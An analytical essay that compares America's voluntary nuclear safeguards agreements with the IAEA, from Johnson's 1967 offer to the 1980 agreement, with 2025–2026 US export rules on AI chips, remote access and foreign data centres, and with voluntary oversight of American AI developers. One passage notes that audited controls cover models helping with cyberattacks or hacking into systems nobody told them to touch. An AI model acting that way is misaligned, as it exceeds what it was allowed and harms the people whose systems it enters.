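In December 1967 Britain joined the United States in offering to open its civil industry much more widely. Turning that promise into an agreement took Britain almost nine years. Agreements of this kind are called voluntary offers, because no treaty requires a nuclear-weapon state to make them. The other nuclear powers signed theirs later:

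| State | Signed | In force | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | September 1976 | August 1978 | Civil nuclear material throughout the country, with exclusions for national security |
| France | July 1978 | September 1981 | Material that France designates, in plants it lists |
| Soviet Union | February 1985 | June 1985 | Peaceful plants that the Soviet Union lists, from which the Agency chooses |
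| China | September 1988 | September 1989 | Civil plants that China lists, from which the Agency chooses |

The British agreement is the broadest of the four. It covers Britain's whole civil nuclear industry except for plants the government withdraws, while the other three governments chose which plants to include. Under all four agreements, listed plants are eligible for inspection, but the Agency inspects only as many as it has the money and reason to.

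### How much credit the American example deserves

The case for American influence is strongest with Britain. Britain opened its Bradwell reactor to inspection soon after the United States opened Yankee, and the two governments had been trying for years to agree on a common Western policy on safeguards. But Britain had its own reasons, because it sold reactors abroad and wanted buyers to accept inspectors. The British already favoured inspection, so the United States may have done little more than go first.

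The link is weaker for France, which signed in 1978 although it was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not join until 1992. Euratom was already inspecting France's civil plants, so admitting the Agency too was a smaller change than it would have been for the Soviet Union. The French nuclear industry was competing for customers who had to accept the Agency's inspectors, and the commercial complaint of 1967 applied to French firms as much as to American ones. By 1978 Britain and the United States had signed agreements, which would have made a French refusal more conspicuous.

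Fisher was addressing the Soviet Union, which signed an inspection agreement almost 21 years after he spoke. In 1982 it announced that it was prepared to open some of its peaceful plants to inspection. By then too much had changed to trace the decision to Yankee. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had been in force since 1970, and its members without nuclear weapons had repeatedly complained that the nuclear powers escaped the burden of inspection. Once the American agreement took effect in December 1980, the Soviet Union was the only nuclear-weapon state in the treaty without one.

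Moscow seems more likely to have been responding to this isolation than returning a favour from 1964. The American offer contributed, because without it and the British one there would have been no group for the Soviet Union to be missing from. But its influence was slow and indirect, and a negotiator in Geneva could not have counted on it.

China, which was also outside the treaty until 1992, joined the Agency in 1984 and said the next year that it would open some of its civil plants. By the time it signed an agreement to do so, the four other nuclear-weapon states had all made voluntary offers, and China was buying power reactors abroad and had reason to present itself as a reliable customer. The American example deserves at most a small share of the credit.

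The Soviet refusal made the American offer more useful to the allies of the United States. Canada's request to Washington and London in September 1967 was based on that refusal. If the United States had opened Yankee to inspection only if the Soviet Union opened a reactor too, it would have had no inspected power station to point to when its allies raised the matter.

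## Equal treatment: Johnson's 1967 offer and the agreement that carried it out

By the autumn of 1967, the United States had only four reactors under inspection, while the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty would open its allies' entire civil nuclear industries to inspection. Most of the allies had accepted that the Soviet Union would admit no inspectors, so they pressed Washington about opening the rest of the American nuclear industry.

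### From four reactors to a whole industry

Before the treaty, safeguards generally came with foreign nuclear supplies, as they did under Japan's agreement of 1963, so a Japanese company that could do without those supplies could avoid inspection. Article III removed that option. The American draft of 2 November 1967 applied safeguards to all nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" on a state's territory or under its control, whoever had supplied it. The complete draft of January 1968 gave the treaty a first term of 25 years.

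The American agreement of 1964 was much narrower. *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967), a news agency report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, put the number of American reactors that might be opened at more than 80, so the Agency was inspecting about one in twenty. The agreement covered no reactor fuel factories, although these had manufacturing secrets and foreign competitors.

In November 1967 Herbert Scoville, an assistant director of ACDA, led a team of American experts to Japan to discuss this. According to the U.S. Department of State, his hosts said they did not intend to make nuclear weapons, but that it would be completely unbearable if the treaty obstructed their research. Japanese industry was worried about espionage. Scoville told them that inspecting all plants instead of certain ones was only a minor difference. He said America's own experience with the Agency's inspectors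 had been quite satisfactory, and that American industry would not object to inspections throughout the country. In 1960 officials had foreseen this use of the "field laboratory", though the experience he cited came from a few reactors and one reprocessing campaign.

Washington could not write an equal duty to accept safeguards into the treaty because of the Soviet Union. American officials told a Romanian minister in March 1968 that Moscow would refuse any treaty that imposed safeguards on every member. They had told India a month earlier that such a clause might keep out one country whose membership was essential. A nuclear power could therefore accept equal treatment only by volunteering for it.

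### What the allies knew before the speech

The allies knew about the offer well before Johnson announced it. On 13 September 1967 the German ambassador, Grewe, told the NATO Council that he found the American draft of Article III less objectionable than the Soviet one, partly because an Anglo-American offer to accept safeguards softened it. At the same meeting Canada made its request that Washington and London give the undertaking publicly. A public promise would be harder to change than a private assurance to ambassadors, and allied governments could quote it to their parliaments and manufacturers.

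Italy's representative, however, told the Council on 10 October that the Anglo-American offer did not satisfy his country, which still felt strongly about discrimination.

Two days later Foster, the head of ACDA, assured West Germany's ambassador in Washington that under such an offer nobody would be asking Euratom to accept more than the United States did. On 13 October Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk that Bonn had already given up two demands for the sake of agreement with the Soviet Union. It had wanted safeguards to apply to every country, and it had wanted the treaty to lay down a principle of non-discrimination in peaceful uses. He argued that the treaty would inevitably divide countries into those with nuclear weapons and those without, but that it did not have to extend that division to civil industry. West Germany would accept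 an arrangement in which the United States and Britain volunteered for controls and France stayed under Euratom's, but not "double controls", with the Agency's inspectors added to Euratom's.

This letter is better evidence of how much the offer mattered than the compliments that came in December, because governments tend to be polite about a president's speech. Brandt was bargaining in private, and he treated the offer as one of the conditions for German consent.

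Bonn then increased its demands. In its note of 21 November, it asked the United States to put off ratifying the treaty until Euratom and the Agency had reached a satisfactory agreement. It also suggested that safeguards would discriminate less if they applied, as Sweden had proposed, to all nuclear exports, including sales to the nuclear powers.

### The offer of 2 December

Johnson spoke on the twenty-fifth anniversary of the first man-made chain reaction, which physicists had set off in Chicago. He said the United States was not asking other countries to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself. When safeguards came into use under the treaty, the United States would let the Agency apply them to all its nuclear activities, public and private, "excluding only those with direct national security significance".

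The Press reported that the exclusion would keep inspectors out of only six reactors, all in military establishments. That count must have left out the dozens of reactors in the Navy's submarines. The report also quoted officials in Washington who said the United States had never before publicly offered its nuclear plants for inspection, though McCone had done so in 1960 and Fisher in 1964. It described diplomats as surprised, though those accredited to NATO almost certainly were not.

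Johnson's offer was more cautious than the Yankee offer in one respect, because it would take effect only once the treaty's safeguards were in use elsewhere. Fisher had opened Yankee regardless of what other countries did. The condition was reasonable, since the aim was to match the burden on inspected countries and they would bear none until inspections began, but it also let the United States take its time.

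Fred Mulley, Britain's disarmament minister, made a similar promise on 4 December. President Saragat of Italy welcomed Johnson's announcement at once. Brandt called it "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls".

### How much the offer changed

The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation later judged that the two offers were "instrumental" in getting the main industrial countries to accept the treaty, and said that West Germany, Japan and others had stressed the offers' importance in public statements. The record of the following weeks supports a more modest claim.

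On 5 December Fisher reported to the President that official reaction in Germany and Italy had been very favourable, and he hoped it would soften the two countries' positions. The NATO Council met the next day to consider three versions of one sentence in Article III. In the American version, a country would accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement" that it negotiated with the Agency. The Soviet delegate's version mentioned the Agency's own safeguards system before the agreement, and a British version referred plainly to IAEA safeguards. The British government thought the American and Soviet texts differed only by a comma. But for the Euratom countries, the wording affected whether the Agency would check Euratom's inspections or impose its own.

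Grewe told the Council that only the American version seemed to leave room for a deal between Euratom and the Agency. Even then, Bonn wanted four political assurances:

- Inspectors would deal only with nuclear material.
- The United States would take account of progress between Euratom and the Agency before it ratified.
- Those talks would begin as soon as countries had signed the treaty, with no Soviet veto.
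- Safeguards would be reciprocal and non-discriminatory.

Italy's representative had reservations about all three versions and could support none of them.

Four days after the speech, West Germany was still asking for equality and Italy was still refusing to agree. But the Council faced a question that an American promise could hardly settle. Even if the United States had opened every one of its reactors, the Belgians and the Germans would not have known what would happen to Euratom's inspectors. The demand for reciprocity probably referred to the Soviet Union, which had promised nothing.

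The best evidence for the Bureau's view is a letter that Chancellor Kiesinger sent Johnson within days of the speech. He welcomed the offer and conceded that nobody could expect the Soviet Union to follow the American example. He asked only that Moscow agree to let the Agency verify Euratom's safeguards. He later told the American ambassador that he regarded this letter as replacing the note of 21 November, which had proposed denying the treaty's rights to governments that refused safeguards. The offer seems to have helped Kiesinger drop that proposal.

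The deadlock over the wording ended in mid-January 1968, when Roshchin, the Soviet negotiator in Geneva, agreed to the American sentence. He did so after the United States added an assurance that any such agreement must enable the Agency to show that no diversion was taking place. American officials thought Moscow feared delay, since a conference of non-nuclear countries was due in August and might demand changes. Johnson (1968), in *Statement by the President on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, announced on 18 January that the text now had "an agreed safeguards article", but did not mention his own offer.

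From then on the allies complained mostly about other things. The German disarmament ambassador, Schnippenkoetter, said in late January that Article III was largely satisfactory as a basis for talks with the Agency. Bonn's memorandum of 6 March asked for firmer promises of disarmament, a clause against nuclear blackmail and a review of the treaty every five years. Italy proposed guarantees of fuel supply and a right to leave every 25 years. The American embassy in Rome reported that Italians still approached the treaty like a dose of castor oil. Japan welcomed the offer but also wanted a general review of the Agency's safeguards once the treaty took effect. This fits ACDA's opinion in December that the allies' real difficulties were with the promises about weapons.

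The offer had little effect outside the alliance. In February 1968 Washington told India that the American and British offers should meet the fear of commercial discrimination. Vikram Sarabhai, who had succeeded Bhabha as head of India's atomic energy programme, still called the treaty discriminatory, because it would not limit the nuclear powers' build-up of arms and would leave China free to continue its own. On 18 April an Indian cabinet committee decided against signing the treaty as it stood. An ACDA official told the Romanians that the offer had reduced discrimination, but that Romania would be no safer even if the Soviet Union accepted inspectors too, because its protection came from the inspection of countries without nuclear weapons.

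Italy signed the treaty in January 1969, West Germany that November and Japan in February 1970. Italy and West Germany ratified it in May 1975 and Japan in June 1976. The Agency's Board did not approve the American agreement until September 1976, so all three governments bound themselves before Johnson's promise had become a binding agreement. The offer can fairly be called "instrumental" in the sense that it removed one obstacle, chiefly for West Germany. The treaty also needed Soviet consent and a place for Euratom, which the offer did not provide.

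### The cost of inspecting everything

The treaty entered into force in March 1970. The Board then set up a Safeguards Committee, in which nearly 50 governments took part, to work out the terms for the Agency's inspections of the treaty's members. Inspecting the United States and Britain in full under their offers would have doubled the safeguards budget. Members share the Agency's costs, so West Germany and Japan would have helped to pay for inspecting their own competitors.

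Australia proposed that inspectors fully inspect only plants that were of advanced design or commercially sensitive, which would concentrate their work where competition was strongest. A large power station of ordinary design could then go without regular visits, but a new type of fuel factory would receive them.

Australia and several other countries also wanted every eligible plant to carry some of the burden, so that even plants the Agency did not inspect regularly would send in their designs, let inspectors check them, keep accounts and submit reports. The Agency feared that the paperwork would overwhelm its staff, so the negotiators let it decide which plants, if any, would have these lighter duties. They put the rules for those plants in a protocol to the main agreement.

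### What the agreement of 1977 provides

The United States and the Agency signed the agreement in Vienna on 18 November 1977. President Carter sent it to the Senate in February 1978, and the Senate consented unanimously on 2 July 1980. It took effect on 9 December 1980, thirteen years after Johnson's speech. The Agency publishes it as INFCIRC/288.

Under the agreement, the United States alone lists the eligible facilities, which are those with no direct national security significance, and the Agency alone selects facilities from that list. This was a clear improvement on 1960 and 1964, when the American government had chosen every reactor itself. The government could still keep a plant off the list, but it could not steer inspectors towards an old plant that was on it.

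At a selected plant the Agency must use the same procedures as at similar plants in non-nuclear-weapon states. Its main tool is the kind of material balance that inspectors had relied on at West Valley. For each area of a plant the Agency reports a figure for material unaccounted for, with its margin of error:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Inspectors would follow the same procedure at an American fuel factory as at a Japanese one, making their own measurements at both. The agreement also requires the Agency to ask for no more information than it needs. If the United States regards a design as especially sensitive, inspectors can study it on American premises instead of taking it to Vienna.

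Inspectors in a country without nuclear weapons look for diversion to weapons, while inspectors in the United States look for withdrawals of material "other than in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", according to the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Those terms are loose, and allow the United States to move material from a selected plant to one that is off the list if it notifies the Agency beforehand. Safeguards on that material then end. The United States may also take the plant itself off the list, without advance notice in exceptional circumstances. The violation inspectors could discover is therefore an unannounced withdrawal.

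Unlike the earlier agreements, the new one contains no general promise to keep the inspected plants or their plutonium out of military use. It does keep part of the older system of substitution, because it requires the United States to have at least as much material under safeguards as its earlier agreements with the Agency would have covered. In August 1981 the Agency therefore selected a disused government research reactor where plutonium was stored, to meet an existing obligation covering two kilograms.

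The table compares the duties of a civil plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state with those of American plants in each position.

| | Plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state | American plant, selected for inspection | American plant, selected under the protocol | American plant, on the list only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends designs to the Agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sends accounting reports to the Agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
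| Receives routine inspections | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Government may take it off the list | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treaty forbids using its material in bombs | Yes | No | No | No |

The Bureau explains the right of removal as a precaution in case a plant became involved in national security work. The agreement's text is broader and lets the United States add or remove plants "as it deems appropriate". If inspectors become a nuisance, an American manufacturer could at least ask the government to remove its plant, an option its German competitor does not have. But removing a plant for its owner's convenience would spoil the example the government had set.

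The agreement is harder to end than the one for Yankee, which either side could end on six months' notice. It lasts as long as the United States belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the agreement no longer serves its purpose, either party can ask for changes. Either can give six months' notice only if they fail to agree on those changes. The Senate asked the President to set up a system within the government to run the agreement. This led to a steering group for policy, with one team to oversee how the agreement is carried out and another to negotiate details with the Agency, all chaired by the State Department.

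### Two reactors and a fuel factory

In December 1980 the United States gave the Agency a list of more than 200 plants. Early the next year the Agency selected three of them: two working commercial power reactors and one reactor fuel factory. Inspectors began visiting while the two sides were still negotiating each plant's attachment, which set out how inspections would work there. The first attachments came into force in early 1982, when the Agency also put two more fuel factories under the protocol.

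Choosing three plants made the offer affordable but raised a new question of fairness. If c is the yearly cost of inspection to a plant, a German plant bears c every year. An American plant bears it only if the Agency selects it, so with a share p of eligible plants under inspection its average cost is

p × c

With 3 plants out of 200, p is 1.5 per cent, and the average American plant would avoid about 98 per cent of the cost that its German equivalent bore. On this measure, Johnson's offer did little to reduce a foreign competitor's disadvantage.

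The average is misleading, though, because the Agency did not choose at random. It told its Board that it would apply Australia's criteria, and it concentrated on the few fuel factories. By the end of 1984 it had selected every American factory making fuel for commercial power reactors, either for inspection or under the protocol. In that part of the industry, where secrets and competition mattered most, American firms did share much of the burden. Until 1988 the Agency took only two of the roughly one hundred American power reactors at a time, replacing them about every two years. But a visit is a small burden for a power station, so the owners of German ones lost little by the difference.

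Each time inspectors moved on to a new set of plants, the old ones dropped out of inspection. This rotation was meant to be fair to American firms, since a company under inspection could complain that its American rivals were not being inspected. The agreement requires the Agency to take account of the American government's duty to treat similar firms alike.

The boldest selection was the Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, which the United States put on the list in July 1983 and the Agency inspected from August 1983 to July 1985. A centrifuge plant enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in long rows of connected machines called cascades. Inspectors could enter the cascade halls without notice a limited number of times, whereas in 1964 the American government had wanted to keep inspectors at the perimeter of such plants.

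Portsmouth met both of Australia's criteria, since its design was advanced and Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were already enriching uranium together by centrifuge. Inspection there exposed the United States to the same risk that Japanese and German companies had complained about in 1967. The inspections did not last long, because the Department of Energy ended the project in June 1985 for unrelated reasons. The United States took the plant off the list after workers had removed the nuclear material.

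### Weapons material, and the number of sites since

The Agency had few plants to visit, but its money still ran short. It selected no American facilities from 1990 to 1993 because of its budget, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a page from DTIRP, the Defense Department programme that prepares American sites for inspection. Inspections resumed in 1994, with the United States reimbursing the cost. At least for these inspections, this removed the funding obstacle that the Safeguards Committee had foreseen in 1970.

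The inspections had a different purpose by September 1993, when President Clinton announced that the United States would place material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors checked highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at Hanford, a site in Washington State that had made plutonium for weapons. A third store held uranium that the United States had removed from Kazakhstan in 1994 under Project Sapphire.

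This came closer than anything before it to answering the charge about who keeps the weapons, because Clinton had said the material would not go back into them. Other governments could learn almost nothing about the American arsenal from a clean report on a power station, but a clean report on a store of surplus plutonium showed them that this part of the stock was still out of use. The Bureau describes the aim as showing that dismantling weapons was irreversible. That depended on American policy, since the agreement would allow the United States to take the material back after notifying the Agency. Inspection meant that it could not easily do so in secret.

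DTIRP lists four sites that the Agency inspected monthly in the mid-2000s: Y-12, Hanford, a store of enriched uranium at Savannah River in South Carolina, and the plant at Lynchburg, Virginia, that held the material from Kazakhstan. Three of the four were government sites, and none was a power station. The Agency was then routinely applying safeguards at over 900 facilities in 71 countries. On the same page, DTIRP says the main American worry about inspection is the loss of classified and proprietary information, and it urges plant managers to help the Agency find efficient methods.

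The list of eligible plants has grown. In 1998 it held 214 plants licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civil reactors and fuel factories, and 36 belonging to the Department of Energy. Equal treatment also came to require more, because in the 1990s the Agency began asking other countries to sign an additional protocol that gave it more information and wider access. The United States signed its own in June 1998, but it came into force only in January 2009, according to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets*.

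The most recent official figures for licensed plants are in the NRC's *U.S.–IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a page last updated in December 2020. More than 250 plants have been on the list at some time since 1980, and the Agency has inspected twelve of them. Four were sending it accounting data in 2020. The NRC's figures leave out the Department of Energy's sites, where most of the surplus weapons material is, and do not include the number of plants of either kind that inspectors were visiting. Judging by the selections of the 1980s and the four sites of the 2000s, there have probably always been fewer than ten American sites under routine inspection at any one time.

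## What Washington asks of foreign AI data centres and what American ones accept

By the 2000s the IAEA regularly visited only a handful of American nuclear sites, but a signed agreement let it choose which ones. No such agreement covers the data centres where companies train AI models. These data centres hold thousands of specialised chips. American companies design most of the best chips, and the United States government decides who abroad may buy them. By December 2026 it was using that power to find out who rents computing time in foreign data centres, but no foreign government or international body had a right to the same information about American ones.

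The arrangement resembles the bilateral safeguards of the 1950s more than the Agency's system, because the supplier sets the conditions and does the checking. But American inspectors at a foreign reactor were checking whether the host country was making a bomb, while an American official who asks about a data centre in Malaysia mostly wants to know whether a Chinese company is using it.

### The diffusion rule and its repeal

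The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips. It has tightened the rules in stages since October 2022, mainly to keep Chinese companies from obtaining enough computing power for the most capable models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and Group D:5 consists of those under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

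In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and put countries into tiers. It also covered the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, countries and companies that accepted security measures would get the most advanced chips and models in return.

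One part of this framework came close to nuclear inspection. Under the Data Center Validated End-User programme, which BIS had begun in 2024, a foreign data centre could get approval once and then receive chips without a licence for each shipment. In return, it had to accept visits by American officials.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, and in November 2026 it repealed both the rule and the data centre programme. The current measures affecting foreign data centres are as follows.

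| Measure | Issued | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule | January 2025 | Never enforced, repealed in November 2026 |
| Licence terms for chips sold to China | January 2026 | Final rule |
| Special treatment for the United Arab Emirates | July 2026 | In force |
| Rule on remote access to chips | November 2026 | In force, with public comment until 19 January 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Bill in Congress | Proposed |

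In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* attached conditions to some chip sales to China itself. Buyers have to screen their customers and limit remote access. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to carry some means of checking their location.

### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates got the most favourable terms in the Gulf. Until July 2026 it was in a group of countries that BIS watches because of missile technology, and its companies needed licences for advanced chips. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved it into a group of close partners. This made trade in most goods much easier, but BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips and made exceptions for named buyers.

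There are three kinds of approved buyer:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- Two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise.

The rule requires G42 and Core42 either to become American companies by that April date or to apply to keep their approval. West German reactor builders had no similar way to avoid inspection in 1967. Any other company can ask to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. BIS weighs American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's past compliance with export rules.

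Some of the checking takes place in the Emirates, where BIS keeps an export control officer who works with the local authorities. The rule sets no standards for guards, locks or computer security at the data centres. Any such standards are presumably in the companies' own agreements or in the AI cooperation framework the two governments concluded in May 2025.

Saudi Arabia has no published list of this kind and is still in the group that the Emirates left, so its companies need licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department said it would let Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements. The department gave few details of those requirements in its announcement. Other governments therefore cannot easily compare Humain's terms with their own, whereas the Agency published its agreements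 with Japan and the United States in the same series.

### Who is renting the chips

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them elsewhere, which is called remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly among importers of advanced American chips, according to the National Law Review commentary *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

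The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closed this route. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. (The text uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier rules had "AI", following an executive order in September.)

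BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly 16,000 units each.

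An operator cannot avoid it by spreading the work around. Suppose three data centres in different cities each rent 300 H100s to the same Chinese company. Each is well below the threshold alone, but if the operator runs them as one pooled network the total is

3 × 300 × 16,000 = 14.4 million

and the supplier needs a licence. The rule also looks past the first customer. If a Singaporean firm rents the chips and trains a model on them for a Chinese company, that counts as computing for the Chinese company. Shops and social media firms that use chips only to recommend products or posts are exempt, provided they file a report.

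American officials do little of this checking themselves. The supplier must find out what checks the data centre makes on its customers, including who owns or controls them, and be able to produce the answers. If the data centre refuses, the supplier must presume that the chips are for a forbidden use, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), in the National Law Review, describes a refusal a little more mildly, as a red flag that the supplier must clear up before going ahead. Either way, the data centre has to choose between keeping its customer list private and getting the chips, which is much the same choice India faced at Tarapur.

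The rule also applies to chips already installed. If a data centre later starts renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

In its preamble, BIS claims that the 2023 rules already forbade sending chips abroad when a Chinese company was the main remote user, and it advises companies that did so to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. A court might take that as evidence that BIS did not already have them.

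### Five countries and their American neighbours

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. BIS says these countries present a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted to buyers the United States has barred.

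When BIS reviews an application, it will consider how good the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. A government that tolerates evasion risks import restrictions and less favourable treatment under the American system. The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports. These disclosures would give inspectors the beginnings of a record to check, since a data centre uses power in proportion to the number of chips running.

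Companies qualify for the exemption if they or their parent companies are headquartered in the United States and they send monthly reports to BIS, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If an American and a Malaysian company each owned a data centre in Johor with the same chips and security, only the Malaysian company would need a licence to expand.

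The table sets these two beside a data centre in Virginia.

| | American-owned, in Virginia | American-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for each purchase of advanced chips | No | No | Yes |
| Monthly reports to BIS on the chips | No | Yes | Not as a substitute for a licence |
| Supplier must learn about its customers | Not under this rule | Yes | Yes |
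| Licence to rent a Chinese company more than the threshold | Not under this rule | Yes | Yes |

The answers for Virginia follow from what the rule covers, which is exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. If a Chinese company rented 1,000 H100s there, this rule would not require anyone to apply for a licence, though other laws might apply. The American government can watch a data centre on its own soil more easily than one in Johor. That is an argument for lighter paperwork in Virginia, but it would not have answered Bhabha's objection.

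American companies are also subject to the customer checks at their overseas sites, even in the Emirates, because a place on the approved list does not override restrictions based on how a buyer uses the chips. President Trump has made comments about restricting the data centres that American companies run abroad, but it is unclear what policy might follow, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

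### What American companies accept at home

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, with no new regulatory requirements. Each company promised four layers of control: technical safeguards on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports.

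Under the accord, reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), auditors judge "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The controls concern what models can do during training and use, such as helping with cyberattacks or hacking into systems that nobody told them to touch. Auditors will therefore look mainly at a company's procedures and records. They don't have to count chips or establish who is renting them.

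Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Each company can therefore work with an auditor it finds acceptable, and nobody can legally force it to continue. According to the text, turning the steps into law may one day make sense.

A separate arrangement lets the federal government review the most capable models. It too is voluntary, and the White House has kept its text private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported a meeting on it in early August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. In September a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked for publication, arguing that Congress needs the text while it writes its own rules and that the public must be able to oversee a government that reviews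 such models (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, a foreign government also cannot judge whether American developers accept as much as its own data centres do.

Three other checks go further in some respects. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and so see more than a visiting auditor would. Illinois's audit law, SB 315, is mandatory for the developers it covers, while the accord is voluntary. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests American companies' models, sometimes before public release.

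| | Who checks | What they mainly see | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An outside auditor | Company procedures | Yes |
| Private White House framework | The federal government | Models | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working in the company | Models and procedures, as far as the company allows | Yes, by withdrawing its pledge |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors under state law | Company procedures | Not lawfully, if the law covers it |
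| UK AI Security Institute | A foreign government's staff | Models | Yes |

In some of these cases there was more pressure than "yes" suggests. A company would embarrass itself if it threw out its auditor a few months after its chief executive stood beside the President. But embarrassment was also the main thing that held the United States to its 1960s agreements, and those at least gave the Agency a right of entry while they lasted.

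None of the five checks examines a data centre. An evaluator may learn that a model is dangerous without learning where it was trained, on how many chips, or what else the data centre was used for. The American rules for data centres abroad cover who uses the chips and how many they use, but not whether the resulting model is safe. An American company could therefore submit to every check in the table without accepting what BIS expects of a data centre in Malaysia.

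### When an inspector is foreign

When a Burmese or Hungarian inspector visited an American reactor in the 1960s, the visit was international because he reported to the IAEA, which the United States did not control, and entered under an agreement the American government had signed, not because he was a foreigner.

The same two conditions help identify foreign inspectors in AI. An American auditor on the staff of an international agency would be one. A British accountant whom OpenAI hires to audit its procedures is not, because she answers to her firm and its client. The BIS officer in the Emirates is a foreign inspector to the Emiratis, since he answers to Washington and works in their country with their government's consent.

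The British institute meets the first condition. Its staff answer to their own government, and they examine some of the most valuable products that American companies make. This is a real concession by the companies, and a useful precedent to cite against critics who claim that no American developer would show an unreleased model to foreign officials. But the access depends on the developer's consent, so other countries can learn little from it about what the American government would accept. Britain is also one of America's closest allies, and the Yankee inspections would likewise have proved less if the Agency had sent only British staff.

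No international inspector has a right to enter an American data centre. Such an inspector would have to come from a body with many members, including some that Washington does not choose, and work under an agreement that the US government had signed.

### The three charges again

Governments' sharpest public complaints came in January 2025, against the diffusion rule, which put ten members of the European Union in the top tier and the other 17 below them. The European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič immediately expressed concern about limits on sales to selected member states and their companies. They argued that the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls. Morrison Foerster records that BIS abandoned the rule amid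 protests from industry and from American partners and allies, but does not claim that the protests caused the decision.

The European complaint was partly about status, since Washington treated Poland and Portugal as less trustworthy than Spain. It was also about commerce, because a company in Warsaw that wanted a large data centre would have faced limits that its rival in Madrid did not. The Chinese complaint is mostly about security. China wants the chips partly for the purposes the United States fears, and no change in procedure would satisfy it while it cannot get them.

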